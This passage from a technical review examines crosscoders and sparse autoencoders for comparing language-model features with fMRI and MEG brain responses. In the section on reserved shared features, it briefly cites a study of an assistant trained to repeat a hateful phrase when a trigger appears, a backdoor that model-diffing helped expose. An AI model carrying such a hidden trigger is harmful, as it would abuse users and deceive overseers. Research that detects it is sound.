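The net effect in the real data is unknown. Even when comparing two language models, Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's larger overall activations moved the scores of shared features towards the chat side. A cut-off of 0.2 or 0.5 can therefore mean different things in different datasets. A participant with noisier scans could have a different proportion of shared features without representing language any differently.

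### Two artefacts found between language models

Minder and colleagues named the two ways a sparsity penalty leads to false labels. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a short decoder vector that was still useful. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one feature per model.

Their test for both problems is called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature that supposedly belongs only to the chat model and asks how well the feature's chat vector explains the base model's activations. If *f*(*x*) is the feature's strength on text *x*, *d* its chat vector and *h*(*x*) the base activations, the test finds the factor β that minimises

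Σₓ ‖β*f*(*x*)*d* − *h*(*x*)‖²

Researchers do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 indicates that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates that it is equally present in both models. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on what it failed to reconstruct. If the feature explains what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model, its vector has shrunk, and if it explains the reconstruction, other features have taken over its role.

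An earlier version of the paper, *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), gives the counts for dictionaries of 73,728 features. The crosscoder with the penalty had 3,176 features labelled as specific to the chat model and 1,437 labelled as specific to the base model. With BatchTopK, the counts were 134 and 5. On the test for decoupling, 18% of the 3,176 features fell within the typical range of shared features. None of the BatchTopK features did, and they showed almost no shrinkage.

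BatchTopK also made the decoder lengths more informative. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest scores in each crosscoder and added them to the base model's activations, half at a time. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring one, so a high score can be an artefact of how the crosscoder was trained.

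The Brain-LM crosscoder doesn't penalize decoder length, so Complete Shrinkage in its original form shouldn't occur. It is less protected against decoupling. Suppose both systems respond to places in most passages, but the brain doesn't respond when the listener's attention lapses, and only the brain responds when the listener remembers a place the text doesn't mention. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared feature for the common cases and a specific feature for each exception. But it could instead learn just one brain feature and one LM feature, which would both count as specific even though they are usually active together.

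Minder and Dumas expect a limit on active features to favour the solution with a shared feature, because it needs only one active feature in the common cases. But that solution uses three dictionary features instead of two. Their crosscoder had a large dictionary and allowed only about 0.1% of its features to be active at once. The Brain-LM crosscoder has a small dictionary and allows 6%, so using fewer dictionary features may matter more there than keeping fewer of them active.

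Latent Scaling can't be applied directly to brain scans, because a vector with 4,096 entries can't be inserted into a scan with 90,000 voxels, but a similar test is possible. Researchers could compute an LM-specific feature's strengths from the LM alone, fit a new brain vector to those strengths by regression, and check whether it predicts scans from held-out stories. If it did so about as well as the vectors of shared features, the LM-specific label would be wrong. To find decoupled features, they could correlate the strengths of every brain-specific feature with those of every LM-specific feature over time. Minder and Dumas compared decoder directions instead and found 109 such pairs, but 60% of them were active mainly on different texts, which may reflect a real difference in when each model uses a concept.

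### Crowded dictionaries and reserved places

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute exclusive features that mix unrelated patterns to competition for places in the dictionary. This competition is probably stronger with brain data, because scanner noise also takes up places. Representing a disturbance that affects thousands of voxels in many scans lowers the loss more than representing a rare response to a particular topic. Some brain-specific features may therefore be artefacts and others mixtures of several responses, which would help explain why 青木 and colleagues found so many of them hard to interpret.

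To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, gave each one the same decoder vector in both models, and applied only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, so the exclusive features can be more specific. When they compared an ordinary assistant with one trained to repeat a hateful phrase under certain conditions, most exclusive features had a single clear meaning and about 90% related to that behaviour. A Brain-LM crosscoder couldn't use identical decoder vectors for both systems, but it could force the two vectors to have equal lengths. It also has no sparsity penalty to reduce, so it would need to allow extra active features for the shared group instead.

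Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder also reserves parts of its dictionary for features exclusive to model A and features exclusive to model B, and the rest is shared. It computes A's exclusive features from A's activations alone and uses them to reconstruct only A's activations. The decoder vectors of these features for B are exactly zero, which almost never happens in a standard crosscoder. Even for the 500 most Llama-specific features in a standard crosscoder comparing Llama and Qwen, the Qwen decoder vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

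Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, which is very likely true of the Brain-LM crosscoder. In every design, the exclusive concepts appeared later in training than the shared ones. The tested design also produced more false positives than the standard crosscoder. Some features it marked as exclusive were really shared, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they are looking for candidates for further safety checks, and for that purpose missing a feature is worse than flagging an extra one.

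False positives do more harm when the claim is about what only the brain represents. If a group of features were reserved for the brain, it would fill up whether or not the brain had that many features of its own, and much of it could be scanner noise. Reserving the group might still be useful, because noise captured there no longer contaminates the shared features. But researchers would choose the size of each group, so a result like "24% shared" would no longer be a finding.

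Jiralerspong and Bricken also limit what "exclusive" means. They found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely the model follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama may also represent those positions, but it has no single direction in its activations that corresponds to Qwen's. Similarly, a brain-specific feature for negative emotion wouldn't show that the LM has no information about it. The LM could spread that information over several features, or represent it in a layer that the crosscoder didn't use.

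### Finding brain-specific content from prediction errors

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the main outside support for the brain-specific findings, without using a crosscoder. The researchers fitted encoding models from GPT-2 XL to MEG recordings and looked for the words for which the models predicted brain responses worst. Eight people read one chapter of a Harry Potter book and four read another, with each word on the screen for half a second. Another person listened to six stories from *The Moth*, from the collection LeBel and colleagues used for fMRI.

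Zhou and colleagues ranked sentences by average squared error and compared the 100 worst with 100 well-predicted ones. GPT-3 proposed descriptions of how the two groups differed, and a second language model checked each description on sentences that GPT-3 hadn't used. For the Harry Potter data, the best descriptions of the badly predicted sentences included emotional intensity, conflict between characters and complex grammar. Eight of the top ten descriptions had *p*-values below 0.05. Ten people also judged which sentence of a pair fitted a description better. They tended to choose the badly predicted sentence for the top descriptions but not for the bottom ones. Zhou and colleagues based their conclusion about social, emotional and physical knowledge on these descriptions. Fine-tuning language models on tasks in these areas improved their match with the brain recordings.

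Tone of voice could explain why negative emotion looks brain-specific in listeners in the crosscoder result, but it can't explain the errors for people who read silently in the MEG study. The MEG study is therefore stronger evidence on this point.

The agreement is weaker for spoken stories, which the crosscoder uses. Of the top ten descriptions for *The Moth*, only one had a *p*-value below 0.05, and it concerned fiction or exaggeration. The three that mentioned emotion had *p*-values of 0.09, 0.17 and 0.20. With a single listener, the test may have lacked the power to detect a real effect, but it doesn't convincingly replicate the reading result. The evidence for physical knowledge is weak in both datasets. In the reading data, the closest description was about characters interacting with their environment, and it had a *p*-value of 0.059.

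Squared error is also an imperfect guide to what an LM lacks. If an emotional sentence causes a larger brain response than a neutral one, its error will be larger even when the encoding model captures the same proportion of both responses. Dividing each sentence's error by the size of its response, or by how much the response varies between repetitions, would address this.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find content that only the LM represents. One could instead predict LM activations from brain recordings, but the result would be hard to interpret. Noise in the recordings would make many LM activations unpredictable, and all of these would look LM-specific. A crosscoder avoids fitting two separate regressions, but noise still affects the lengths of its decoder vectors. The evidence for what only the LM represents is therefore weaker than the evidence for what only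 the brain represents, and so far it has no independent support comparable to the MEG study.

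## Predicting brain responses from a language model's sparse features

A crosscoder has to learn its features from a few hours of brain recordings. Several groups avoid this by training a dictionary on a language model alone, then using regression to find which of its features predict each voxel's response. The result is an ordinary encoding model with sparse features in place of raw activations.

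The main advantage of this approach is that far more training data is available. Researchers can even use an existing dictionary, as Lepori and colleagues did for gemma-2-2b. To interpret each feature, they used the public website Neuronpedia to look up passages that activate it. Those passages are unrelated to the brain recordings, so scanner noise can't influence the labels, whereas it can with a crosscoder.

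The dictionary can't contain features that only the brain has, and the method gives only weak evidence about features that only the LM has. If the regression never selects a feature, the brain may lack it, but the feature may also be rare in the stimuli, or the regression may have selected a similar one instead.

### Choosing a few features for each voxel

Most of the results from Lepori and colleagues use a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its features, about 32,000 in total, form five nested sets: the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all of them. The first set has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the features added in each larger set reduce the remaining error. The first 128 features therefore tend to capture broad properties of a text, while the last 24,000 tend to capture fine detail.

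Lepori and colleagues add one predictor that doesn't come from the dictionary, surprisal, which is the negative log probability that the LM gives to each token, averaged over the sentence. Surprisal is a standard measure of how hard a text is to process, so including it separately lets them ask whether a voxel responds to what a sentence is about or only to how difficult it is.

With 200 sentences and 32,000 features, ridge regression would give nearly every feature a small weight. That could predict well, but it wouldn't produce a list of features anyone could read. Lepori and colleagues therefore use LASSO first, which minimises

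‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

LASSO penalizes the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose two uncorrelated features on the same scale would get weights of 0.5 and 0.05 without a penalty. LASSO subtracts a fixed amount from each, say 0.1, stopping at zero. This leaves 0.4 and 0, so the second feature is dropped. Ridge divides both weights by the same number, say 1.25, which leaves 0.4 and 0.04.

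For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues keep the 8,000 features that best predict it individually, use LASSO to select among them, and fit a ridge regression to the selected features plus surprisal. Refitting is useful because LASSO shrinks the weights of the features it keeps. They do all of this on four-fifths of the sentences and test on the remaining fifth. As mentioned in the first section, sparse features and the full residual stream have nearly equal scores, but this result is for features from the Matryoshka SAE. Features from a more common type of SAE did somewhat worse.

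### Difficulty and content

Tuckute and colleagues had found two main response patterns in these recordings. One varies with how hard a sentence is to process, and the other with how concrete or abstract it is. Lepori and colleagues formed a group of 160 voxels for each end of each pattern by taking the 20 best-matching voxels from each person.

Adding the features to surprisal significantly improved predictions for the abstract and concrete voxels, but made little difference for the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences. Feature 79, which responds to locations and scenes, had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels. Feature 40, which responds to informal talk about emotions and relationships, had a positive weight in 144 of them.

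Lepori and colleagues picked these voxels because their responses to the 200 sentences followed the same pattern. A regression would therefore tend to select the same features for all of them, which makes the agreement between brains less surprising. The result for feature 94, which represents public figures involved in events, is more informative. This feature predicts lower responses in abstract voxels but doesn't reliably predict responses in concrete ones. The earlier analysis put abstract and concrete at opposite ends of one scale, so it couldn't reveal this asymmetry.

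The selected features are also more stable for groups of voxels than for single voxels. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each. Of the 15 features selected most often in each half, 11 were the same. For an individual voxel, only 19–24% of the features selected in either half appeared in both. A claim such as "this voxel responds to scenery and pronouns" is therefore much less reliable than the same claim about a group of voxels.

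Feature 44, one of the two most frequently selected features in the language regions, does not represent content. It is active on the first token of a text. Because Lepori and colleagues average feature strengths over the sentence, a strength of 12 on that token becomes 1.5 in a sentence of 8 tokens and 1 in a sentence of 12. Feature 71 behaves the same way. All 200 sentences have the same number of words, so their averages for these two features indicate how many words the LM split into several tokens, which mostly happens with rare words. The brain may well respond to rare words, but the link between these features and rare words comes from the averaging. Although feature 44 predicts voxels well, counting it as something that brains and LMs share would be a mistake.

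Lepori and colleagues also examined five language regions, which they located in each person by comparing responses to sentences with responses to nonwords. Adding the LM features to surprisal did not significantly improve predictions in the middle frontal gyrus, and it helped most in the anterior temporal region. The same two regions showed the smallest and largest improvements in two other fMRI datasets. In one, five people read 1,000 sentences, and in the other, people listened to nine stories. The story dataset is especially useful because most of the other results in this field also come from stories.

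The features help more in some regions than in others, but much the same features are useful across regions. Features selected for one voxel predicted voxels in other regions about as well as voxels in its own region, with average scores of 0.50 and 0.51. Transfer between people was weaker, at 0.49 compared with 0.61 within a person. Across all the language voxels, the regressions selected 828 different features out of the roughly 11,000 that were active on at least one of the 200 sentences. With so few sentences, the fact that the rest were never selected is not good evidence that the brain lacks them.

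### Voxels tuned to people

Lepori and colleagues call voxels "ghost" voxels if they respond reliably to the sentences but follow neither of the two main patterns. Even the best features predicted them with an average normalised correlation of only about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variance that the stimulus could explain. These voxels are the closest a one-sided method comes to finding brain-specific content. The method can't identify what about the sentences drives them, and it may be the sound of the voice rather than the language.

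A group of 32 ghost voxels was an exception. The features selected for one of them also predicted the others, with the same positive or negative signs. The voxels shared ten features, including those for relationships and emotions, people taking part in events, and possessive pronouns.

To test whether this profile was more than a coincidence, Lepori and colleagues kept the same ten features and searched 1,490 further ghost voxels. The features predicted 275 of them well, with a normalised correlation above 0.5. The team counted a well-predicted voxel as aligned if at least seven of its ten weights had the original sign. Three of the eight people had hardly any aligned voxels. In the other five, 143 of the 178 aligned voxels (80%) lay in the left temporoparietal junction, an area that earlier studies link to reasoning about other people's thoughts. Only 20 of the 86 voxels that were well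 predicted but not aligned (23%) lay there.

The search didn't use voxels' locations, so a voxel's location is an independent check on the interpretation. The evidence is also better than the cortical map for the crosscoder's feature 694, which had no comparison group. However, Lepori and colleagues took the area's boundaries from a map based on other people and don't claim to have located each participant's own region for social reasoning. The label "people" is also broad. Sentences about people tend to contain pronouns, emotions and intentions together, and a set of 200 sentences probably can't separate them.

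### Why general features predict best

When Lepori and colleagues restricted the encoding model to the nested set of the 128 most general features, it predicted the language regions better than all the other 30,000-plus features combined. General features also gave the best predictions for the nine stories. They conclude that the broadest dimensions of the LM's representation are the ones it partly shares with the brain, and that the match doesn't depend on a lot of fine detail.

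At least three other explanations are possible. The first is that many specific features are active on only a few of the 200 sentences, which leaves a regression little data to fit. Lepori and colleagues found that each step of the hierarchy adds between 37 and 51 features active on at least 50 sentences, so a shortage of active features is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A comparison that used only those features at each step would be more decisive.

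The scale of the features could also affect which ones LASSO selects. LASSO penalises large weights, and a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Lepori and colleagues describe standardising the brain responses and surprisal, but not the sparse features. If the general features have larger values on average, the penalty would favour them regardless of what the brain represents. Standardising every feature before selection would rule this out.

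Lepori and colleagues themselves raise the third explanation, which is the recording method. A voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If neighbouring neurons respond to different specific topics, the voxel's signal may reflect only what those topics have in common. The finding would then hold for voxels but not for individual neurons.

### Which types of feature matter

Guo and colleagues used the same approach to ask why the middle layers of a language model predict the brain best. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens that activate it most, with some context, and had it sort the feature into one of five types:

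- semantic, for a common meaning, such as physical objects or fear
- syntactic, for a grammatical role, such as relative pronouns
- lexical, for the form of a word, such as endings like "-ment"
- prediction, for features whose strength follows the LM's uncertainty about the next word
- other, for features with no clear pattern

They then fitted separate encoding models for each type, using data from the eight listeners in LeBel and colleagues' story dataset. The scores below are for layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, where prediction was best.

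| Features used | Correlation with the brain | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random, with the same total variance | 0.213 | 70% |
| Random, with the same number of features | 0.198 | 65% |
| All except semantic | 0.189 | 62% |
| Syntactic | 0.127 | 42% |
| Prediction | 0.087 | 29% |

The headline claim that semantic features recover 94% of peak performance comes from the second row. That percentage is relative to the full dictionary's score, not a noise ceiling, so it doesn't mean that the semantic features explain 94% of the brain's responses. The full dictionary explains only about 9% of the variance in the recordings. Even a random selection of the same number of features gets 65% of the full dictionary's score.

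The shares add up to far more than 100% because different types of feature predict much of the same activity. Guo and colleagues therefore measured how much explained variance disappears when they remove one type. By this measure, semantic features account for 52% of the total, syntactic features for 12%, prediction features for 7% and lexical features for none. Another 28% can't be assigned to any single type. The 52% is a better summary than the 94%, and it is still much larger than the figure for any other type. In Chinese and French listeners, semantic features from Llama-3.1-8B also reached about 93% of the full score.

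In layer 4, 12% of the features are semantic, compared with 41% in layer 24 and 22% in layer 44. The correlation with the brain follows the same pattern, at 0.195, 0.304 and 0.198. Guo and colleagues conclude that the middle layers predict best because they are richest in meaning. That is plausible, but many other properties of a network also change from layer to layer. A direct test would use the same number of semantic features from every layer and check whether the middle layers still predicted best.

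In an experiment they call activation patching, Guo and colleagues also replaced the strengths of the semantic features with their average values and measured how much worse the encoding model's predictions became. They report that explained variance fell by 0.14, compared with 0.05–0.06 for random features. But the full model explained only 0.092 to begin with, and a squared correlation can't fall below zero. A drop of 0.14 makes sense only if they used a different measure, one that becomes negative when predictions are worse than a constant guess. Their second version is easier to interpret. They refitted the regression without the semantic features, and the correlation fell from 0.304 to 0.194.

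Both versions of the replacement change the input to a regression while the recordings stay the same, so they show how much the regression relies on semantic features, but not whether those features have an effect in the brain. Guo and colleagues are fairly careful here, describing the result only as consistent with a causal role.

### Testing a map of meaning

If semantic features correspond to something in the brain, features for different kinds of meaning should predict responses in different regions. Guo and colleagues drew up a table of expected matches from three earlier lines of neuroscience research, and report that they did so before examining their own results.

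| Kind of meaning | Regions expected to respond most |
|---|---|
| Concrete things and living beings | posterior temporal, angular gyrus |
| Events | posterior temporal, inferior frontal |
| Emotions | anterior temporal, dorsomedial prefrontal |
| Social and mental life | inferior frontal, anterior temporal |
| Places | angular gyrus, posterior temporal |

Five kinds of meaning and five regions make 25 possible pairs, and the table marks ten of them as expected. Guo and colleagues measured how well each kind of feature predicted each region and compared the results with the table. The rank correlation was 0.72. This is high, because the table contains only "expected" and "not expected", so even a perfect match would give about 0.85. Seven pairs were statistically significant, and six of these were among the ten expected. If seven pairs were chosen at random, the probability that at least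 six would be expected ones is 0.7%.

Simpler descriptions did worse than the sparse features. Ratings of individual words for concreteness, emotional tone and social content gave a rank correlation of 0.31, and principal components of the activations gave 0.38. This comparison is the study's best argument for using sparse features, since they seem to separate kinds of meaning that the other descriptions mix.

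Some of the match could come from differences between regions that are unrelated to meaning. Overall, semantic features predict the posterior temporal region best and the dorsomedial prefrontal region worst, and the table marks the posterior temporal region three times but the dorsomedial prefrontal region only once. If every kind of meaning predicted a given region equally well, these differences alone would give a rank correlation of about 0.23. That is too small to explain the correlation of 0.72, but subtracting each region's average first would give a cleaner test.

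The table has two smaller problems. Guo and colleagues say that seven pairs were significant, with one outside the expected ten, but then list eight, all expected. They also required at least two of the three research programmes to support each expected pair, but only one supports the pairing of events with the inferior frontal region. These problems would not reverse the result, but they would matter to anyone trying to reproduce it.

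### How reliable the labels and numbers are

Guo and colleagues' results depend on GPT-4 having sorted the features correctly. Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. According to the main text, they moved 11% of the features GPT-4 had labeled semantic into another category, although the detailed table for layer 24 implies 18%. Labels from Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, matched most of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 200.

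Random labeling mistakes would probably not change the conclusions. When Guo and colleagues deliberately changed 20% of the labels, the variance explained only by semantic features fell from 0.048 to 0.035 but was still the largest of any type. The rank correlation with the table fell from 0.72 to 0.58. A systematic mistake is harder to rule out. GPT-4 might call a feature semantic whenever its top words share a topic, even if the feature also tracks how common those words are. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a second LM could easily make the same mistake. The reported human check covers the five broad types but not the five kinds of meaning that the regional test needs.

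A more serious problem is that the study seems to overstate the statistical significance of its reading-time results. Guo and colleagues took a model that predicts how long people look at each word from its length, frequency and surprisal, and added the semantic features, compressed to 50 components. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose by 38.4 for one dataset and by 24.7 for gaze durations in another. They report *p*-values below 0.001 for both, but adding 50 random predictors would raise the log-likelihood by about 25 on average. If all 50 components entered the model as separate predictors, as the description suggests, the first result has a *p*-value of about 0.01 and the second is no better than chance.

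The training details are also inconsistent. Guo and colleagues report 500 million training tokens, but they list 50,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, which is only about 205 million.

The study has probably been peer reviewed, since its acknowledgements include thanks to the reviewers of CoNLL 2026, a conference on computational language learning. The finding that meaning matters more than syntax holds for all eight listeners and agrees with earlier work that didn't use SAEs. It therefore deserves more confidence than the map of meaning, which is new and depends on the subcategory labels. The reading-time result deserves little weight until someone reruns the analysis.

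### What dense activations blur

A sparse description can separate brain regions that look the same in a dense one, as the sum-and-difference example from the first section shows. Suppose one electrode responds only to people and another only to places. With the sparse features "person" and "place", each electrode's response depends on a different feature. With the dense features "sum" and "difference", the first electrode's response is ½ sum + ½ difference, and the second's is ½ sum − ½ difference. Both responses depend equally strongly on both features, so comparing which features matter for each electrode would show no difference.

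In *Back to the Feature*, a 2026 workshop paper, Kleinman and Goldstein report this problem in ECoG recordings of people listening to a story. The same dense dimensions of the LM activations seemed to matter across brain regions and at all times. They then replaced the activations with SAE features and used LASSO to select among them. The features that predicted the superior temporal gyrus, which is close to the auditory cortex, differed from those that predicted the inferior frontal gyrus. The selected features also differed before and after a word began.

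This seems to conflict with Lepori and colleagues' finding that language regions draw on largely the same features, but both could be right. Lepori and colleagues' data don't show timing within a sentence, so two regions that use the same information at different times would look alike in those data but not in ECoG.

LASSO may also exaggerate the differences. If two features are strongly correlated, LASSO often keeps one and drops the other, and a little noise can change which one it keeps. Because of this, Lepori and colleagues got quite different feature lists for the same voxel from the two halves of their data. A difference between two regions is therefore convincing only if it is clearly larger than the difference between two selections for the same region. Testing whether the features selected for one region can predict responses in the other would also help.

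*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) applies the same idea to static word vectors. Zeng and Gallant turn each word vector into a longer list of non-negative strengths, most of them zero, which they call concept atoms. They aim to remove the ambiguity that superposition causes in regression weights. Their model predicted fMRI recordings of people listening to stories as well as a dense model did. It also separated the responses to time, space and number, which overlap in the cortex.

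Time and space are a good test case because English often uses the same words for both, as in "a long road" and "a long wait". But the vectors are static, so the encoding model can separate the two meanings of "long" only by using the neighbouring words.

Lepori and colleagues found that their own features predicted brain responses to their 200 sentences better than Zeng and Gallant's 1,000-feature dictionary did. That comparison doesn't show which way of finding sparse features is better, because one dictionary describes single words and the other describes the activations of a much more capable model. Lepori and colleagues' features also beat a set of 29 yes/no questions that LMs answer about each sentence. On the story data, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between their semantic features and a similar set of questions. Nobody has to interpret the questions afterwards,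 so SAE features need to do more than match their score, for example by finding content that no one thought to ask about.

### Dictionaries for images and for scans

In 2025, some vision researchers took a similar approach, matching single SAE units from an image model directly to voxels instead of fitting a regression on many features. This gives each voxel a simple label, but a voxel that responds to several things may get a label for only one of them. Lepori and colleagues also cite work by Longon, Klindt and Khosla in which separating mixed features with an SAE increased the measured agreement between models and brains. Sparse features may therefore reveal matches that dense activations hide, as well as describe matches already found.

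Other vision researchers have reversed the procedure and learned the dictionary from fMRI recordings. They break each brain response into components, using SAEs and older methods such as principal component analysis. For each component, they collect the pictures people were seeing when it was strongest. A program then searches for the concept that best fits those pictures and scores the fit, so the researchers can compare components from different methods and keep those easiest to interpret. They report thousands of interpretable patterns across the brain.

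A dictionary of this kind can include features that only the brain has, but none that are specific to a model, and it also has to handle scanner noise. Stories are harder to work with than pictures because each picture has its own brain response, while the responses to successive words overlap. A program that labels components from a story would have to use passages several seconds long, much like those that 青木 and colleagues read to interpret their crosscoder.

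## Superposition and unstable dictionaries: whether the features are the right units

A crosscoder or sparse autoencoder always produces a list of features, whether or not the brain or the language model is built from such parts. If the features are artifacts of the fitting procedure, a second run on the same data could give a different list, with different features labelled as shared. The main reason to use features anyway is that, under superposition, comparing neurons or activations directly can make two systems look less alike than they are.

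### Three features in two dimensions

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, define superposition exactly. Let *z* be a list of *n* feature strengths and *y* the activity of *m* neurons or other units. The units are in superposition if

*y* = *Pz*, with *m* < *n*

where *P* is a fixed table of weights. Each unit is a weighted sum of features, and there are more features than units. The directions that represent the features can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

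In an invented example, systems A and B each store three features (mood, time and size) in two units. Mood is 1 for a cheerful sentence and −1 for a gloomy one, time is 1 for the future and −1 for the past, and size is 1 for large things and −1 for small ones. Each sentence involves only one feature.

| Sentence | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|
| cheerful | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| about the future | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
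| about something large | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The opposite sentences reverse all the signs. In both systems, activity in only the first unit indicates mood, activity in only the second indicates time, and equal activity in both indicates size. Anyone who knows the arrangement can therefore read all three features from either system without error.

The usual comparisons miss this. If all six kinds of sentence are equally common, the first units of A and B agree on mood and disagree on size, so their correlation is 0, as is the correlation between the second units. Regression does a little better, since a third of A's first unit minus two-thirds of its second explains a third of the variance in B's first unit. It can't explain more because no linear map can reverse size while leaving mood and time unchanged. A and B would agree perfectly if they were compared on the recovered features.

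Recovery works here because the features are sparse. A sentence that was both cheerful and about the future would give (1, 1) in system A, the same as a sentence about something large. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering long sparse lists from few measurements, gives the conditions for avoiding such confusions. If only *k* of *n* features are active at once and the weights map different sparse lists to activations that are far enough apart, the number of units needed grows roughly as *k* ln(*n*/*k*). For 8 active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 units, up to a constant factor.

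### What the theory derives

Liu and colleagues show that, for a large number of stimuli, an RSA score between two systems in superposition approaches

Tr(*G*ᴬ*G*ᴮ) / √(Tr(*G*ᴬ*G*ᴬ) · Tr(*G*ᴮ*G*ᴮ)), with *G* = *P*ᵀ*P* for each system

Each entry of *G* measures how much the directions of two features overlap, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. The feature strengths don't appear in the formula, so the score depends only on how each system arranges its features. In the example, the numerator is 2 and both traces in the denominator are 10, so the score is 0.2. Linear centred kernel alignment, another common measure, leads to the same formula, and regression scores also depend on the arrangement.

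If two systems arrange the same *n* features at random in *m* units, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, their expected score is about *m*/*n*. With 1,000 features and 100 units, that is about 0.1.

Superposition can reverse a ranking of systems by similarity. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with 1,000 features each, sharing between 70% and 100% of them. Some pairs with partial overlap scored as more similar than pairs with identical features, because the identical pairs included a more heavily compressed system. A ranking of LMs by their raw similarity to the brain could therefore partly reflect how heavily each model compresses its features.

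The derivation assumes that the features have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation. But real features do occur together, as people and pronouns do in stories. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold when features are correlated, but haven't shown that they do. They also assume that the two systems arrange features differently. They cite a partial counterexample, cells that respond to faces, which researchers find in many individuals and species.

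Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on 630 pairs of layers from two families of image models, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs, one layer's sparse features predicted the other layer's activations better than its raw activations did. But they had trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, and the loss rewarded each encoder for reconstructing the other layer as well as its own. The sparse features might have predicted better because of that training, even without superposition. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer would be a fairer test. They leave open whether the result holds for brain recordings.

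### Does separating the features raise agreement?

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained separate autoencoders. They began with small networks that had to compress 64 known features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For each size, they trained two copies from different random starting weights. The copies shared many features but spread them differently over their neurons. Almost every neuron's weights on the shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other copy.

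The team then trained an SAE on each copy and scored how well the two sets of features could be paired up. With 16 or 32 neurons, the features scored much higher than the neurons themselves. With 8 neurons, the score was lower, probably because the two copies had stored few of the same features.

Results for full-sized image networks were mixed. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Using SAE features raised the pairing score in a deep layer of both networks and in a middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the ResNet50 middle layer has simpler features that are already well separated, so the SAE adds errors without much benefit. This is plausible, but they did not independently measure how separated the features were.

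In regressions, one copy's SAE features generally predicted the other copy's neurons better than the first copy's raw neurons did. When the targets were also SAE features, the scores usually fell below those for raw neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect this is because the two autoencoders' errors add up. For brain data, they applied an SAE only to the network, since a regression can recombine the network's separated features to fit each voxel.

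The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which four people each saw 10,000 photographs three times in a 7-tesla scanner. Longon and colleagues predicted the responses of 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in high-level visual areas. For the first participant, replacing raw activations with SAE features raised the prediction score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the transformer. The other three participants showed similar patterns.

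This is direct evidence that superposition can hide some agreement between a network and a brain, but the gain was four times as large for one network as for the other. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may have built useful new features instead of separating existing ones. Language studies haven't found a comparable gain. In Lepori and colleagues' data, sparse features only matched the full residual stream, but 200 sentences may be too few to reveal a small improvement.

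### Same data, different features

Even if features are better units than neurons, an SAE still has to find the right ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder vectors did too. For Pythia 160M, a small LM, 42% of the features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

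Two later studies compared only decoder vectors, with the same cut-off of 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, called a feature stable if it reappeared in each of two other runs.

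| Study | LM | Features in dictionary | Active at once | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | fixed number | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 128 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 256 | 3% |

The last three rows use the same activations and differ only in how many features the SAE may use at once. With a limit of 256, most features were hardly ever active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap when more features were active or the dictionary was larger, and more overlap with longer training.

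Features that are easy to interpret can also be unstable. One of the two SAEs for Pythia 160M had an easily interpreted feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. So a convincing label, such as "negative emotion" for the crosscoder's feature 1013, is not evidence that the feature would appear again in another training run.

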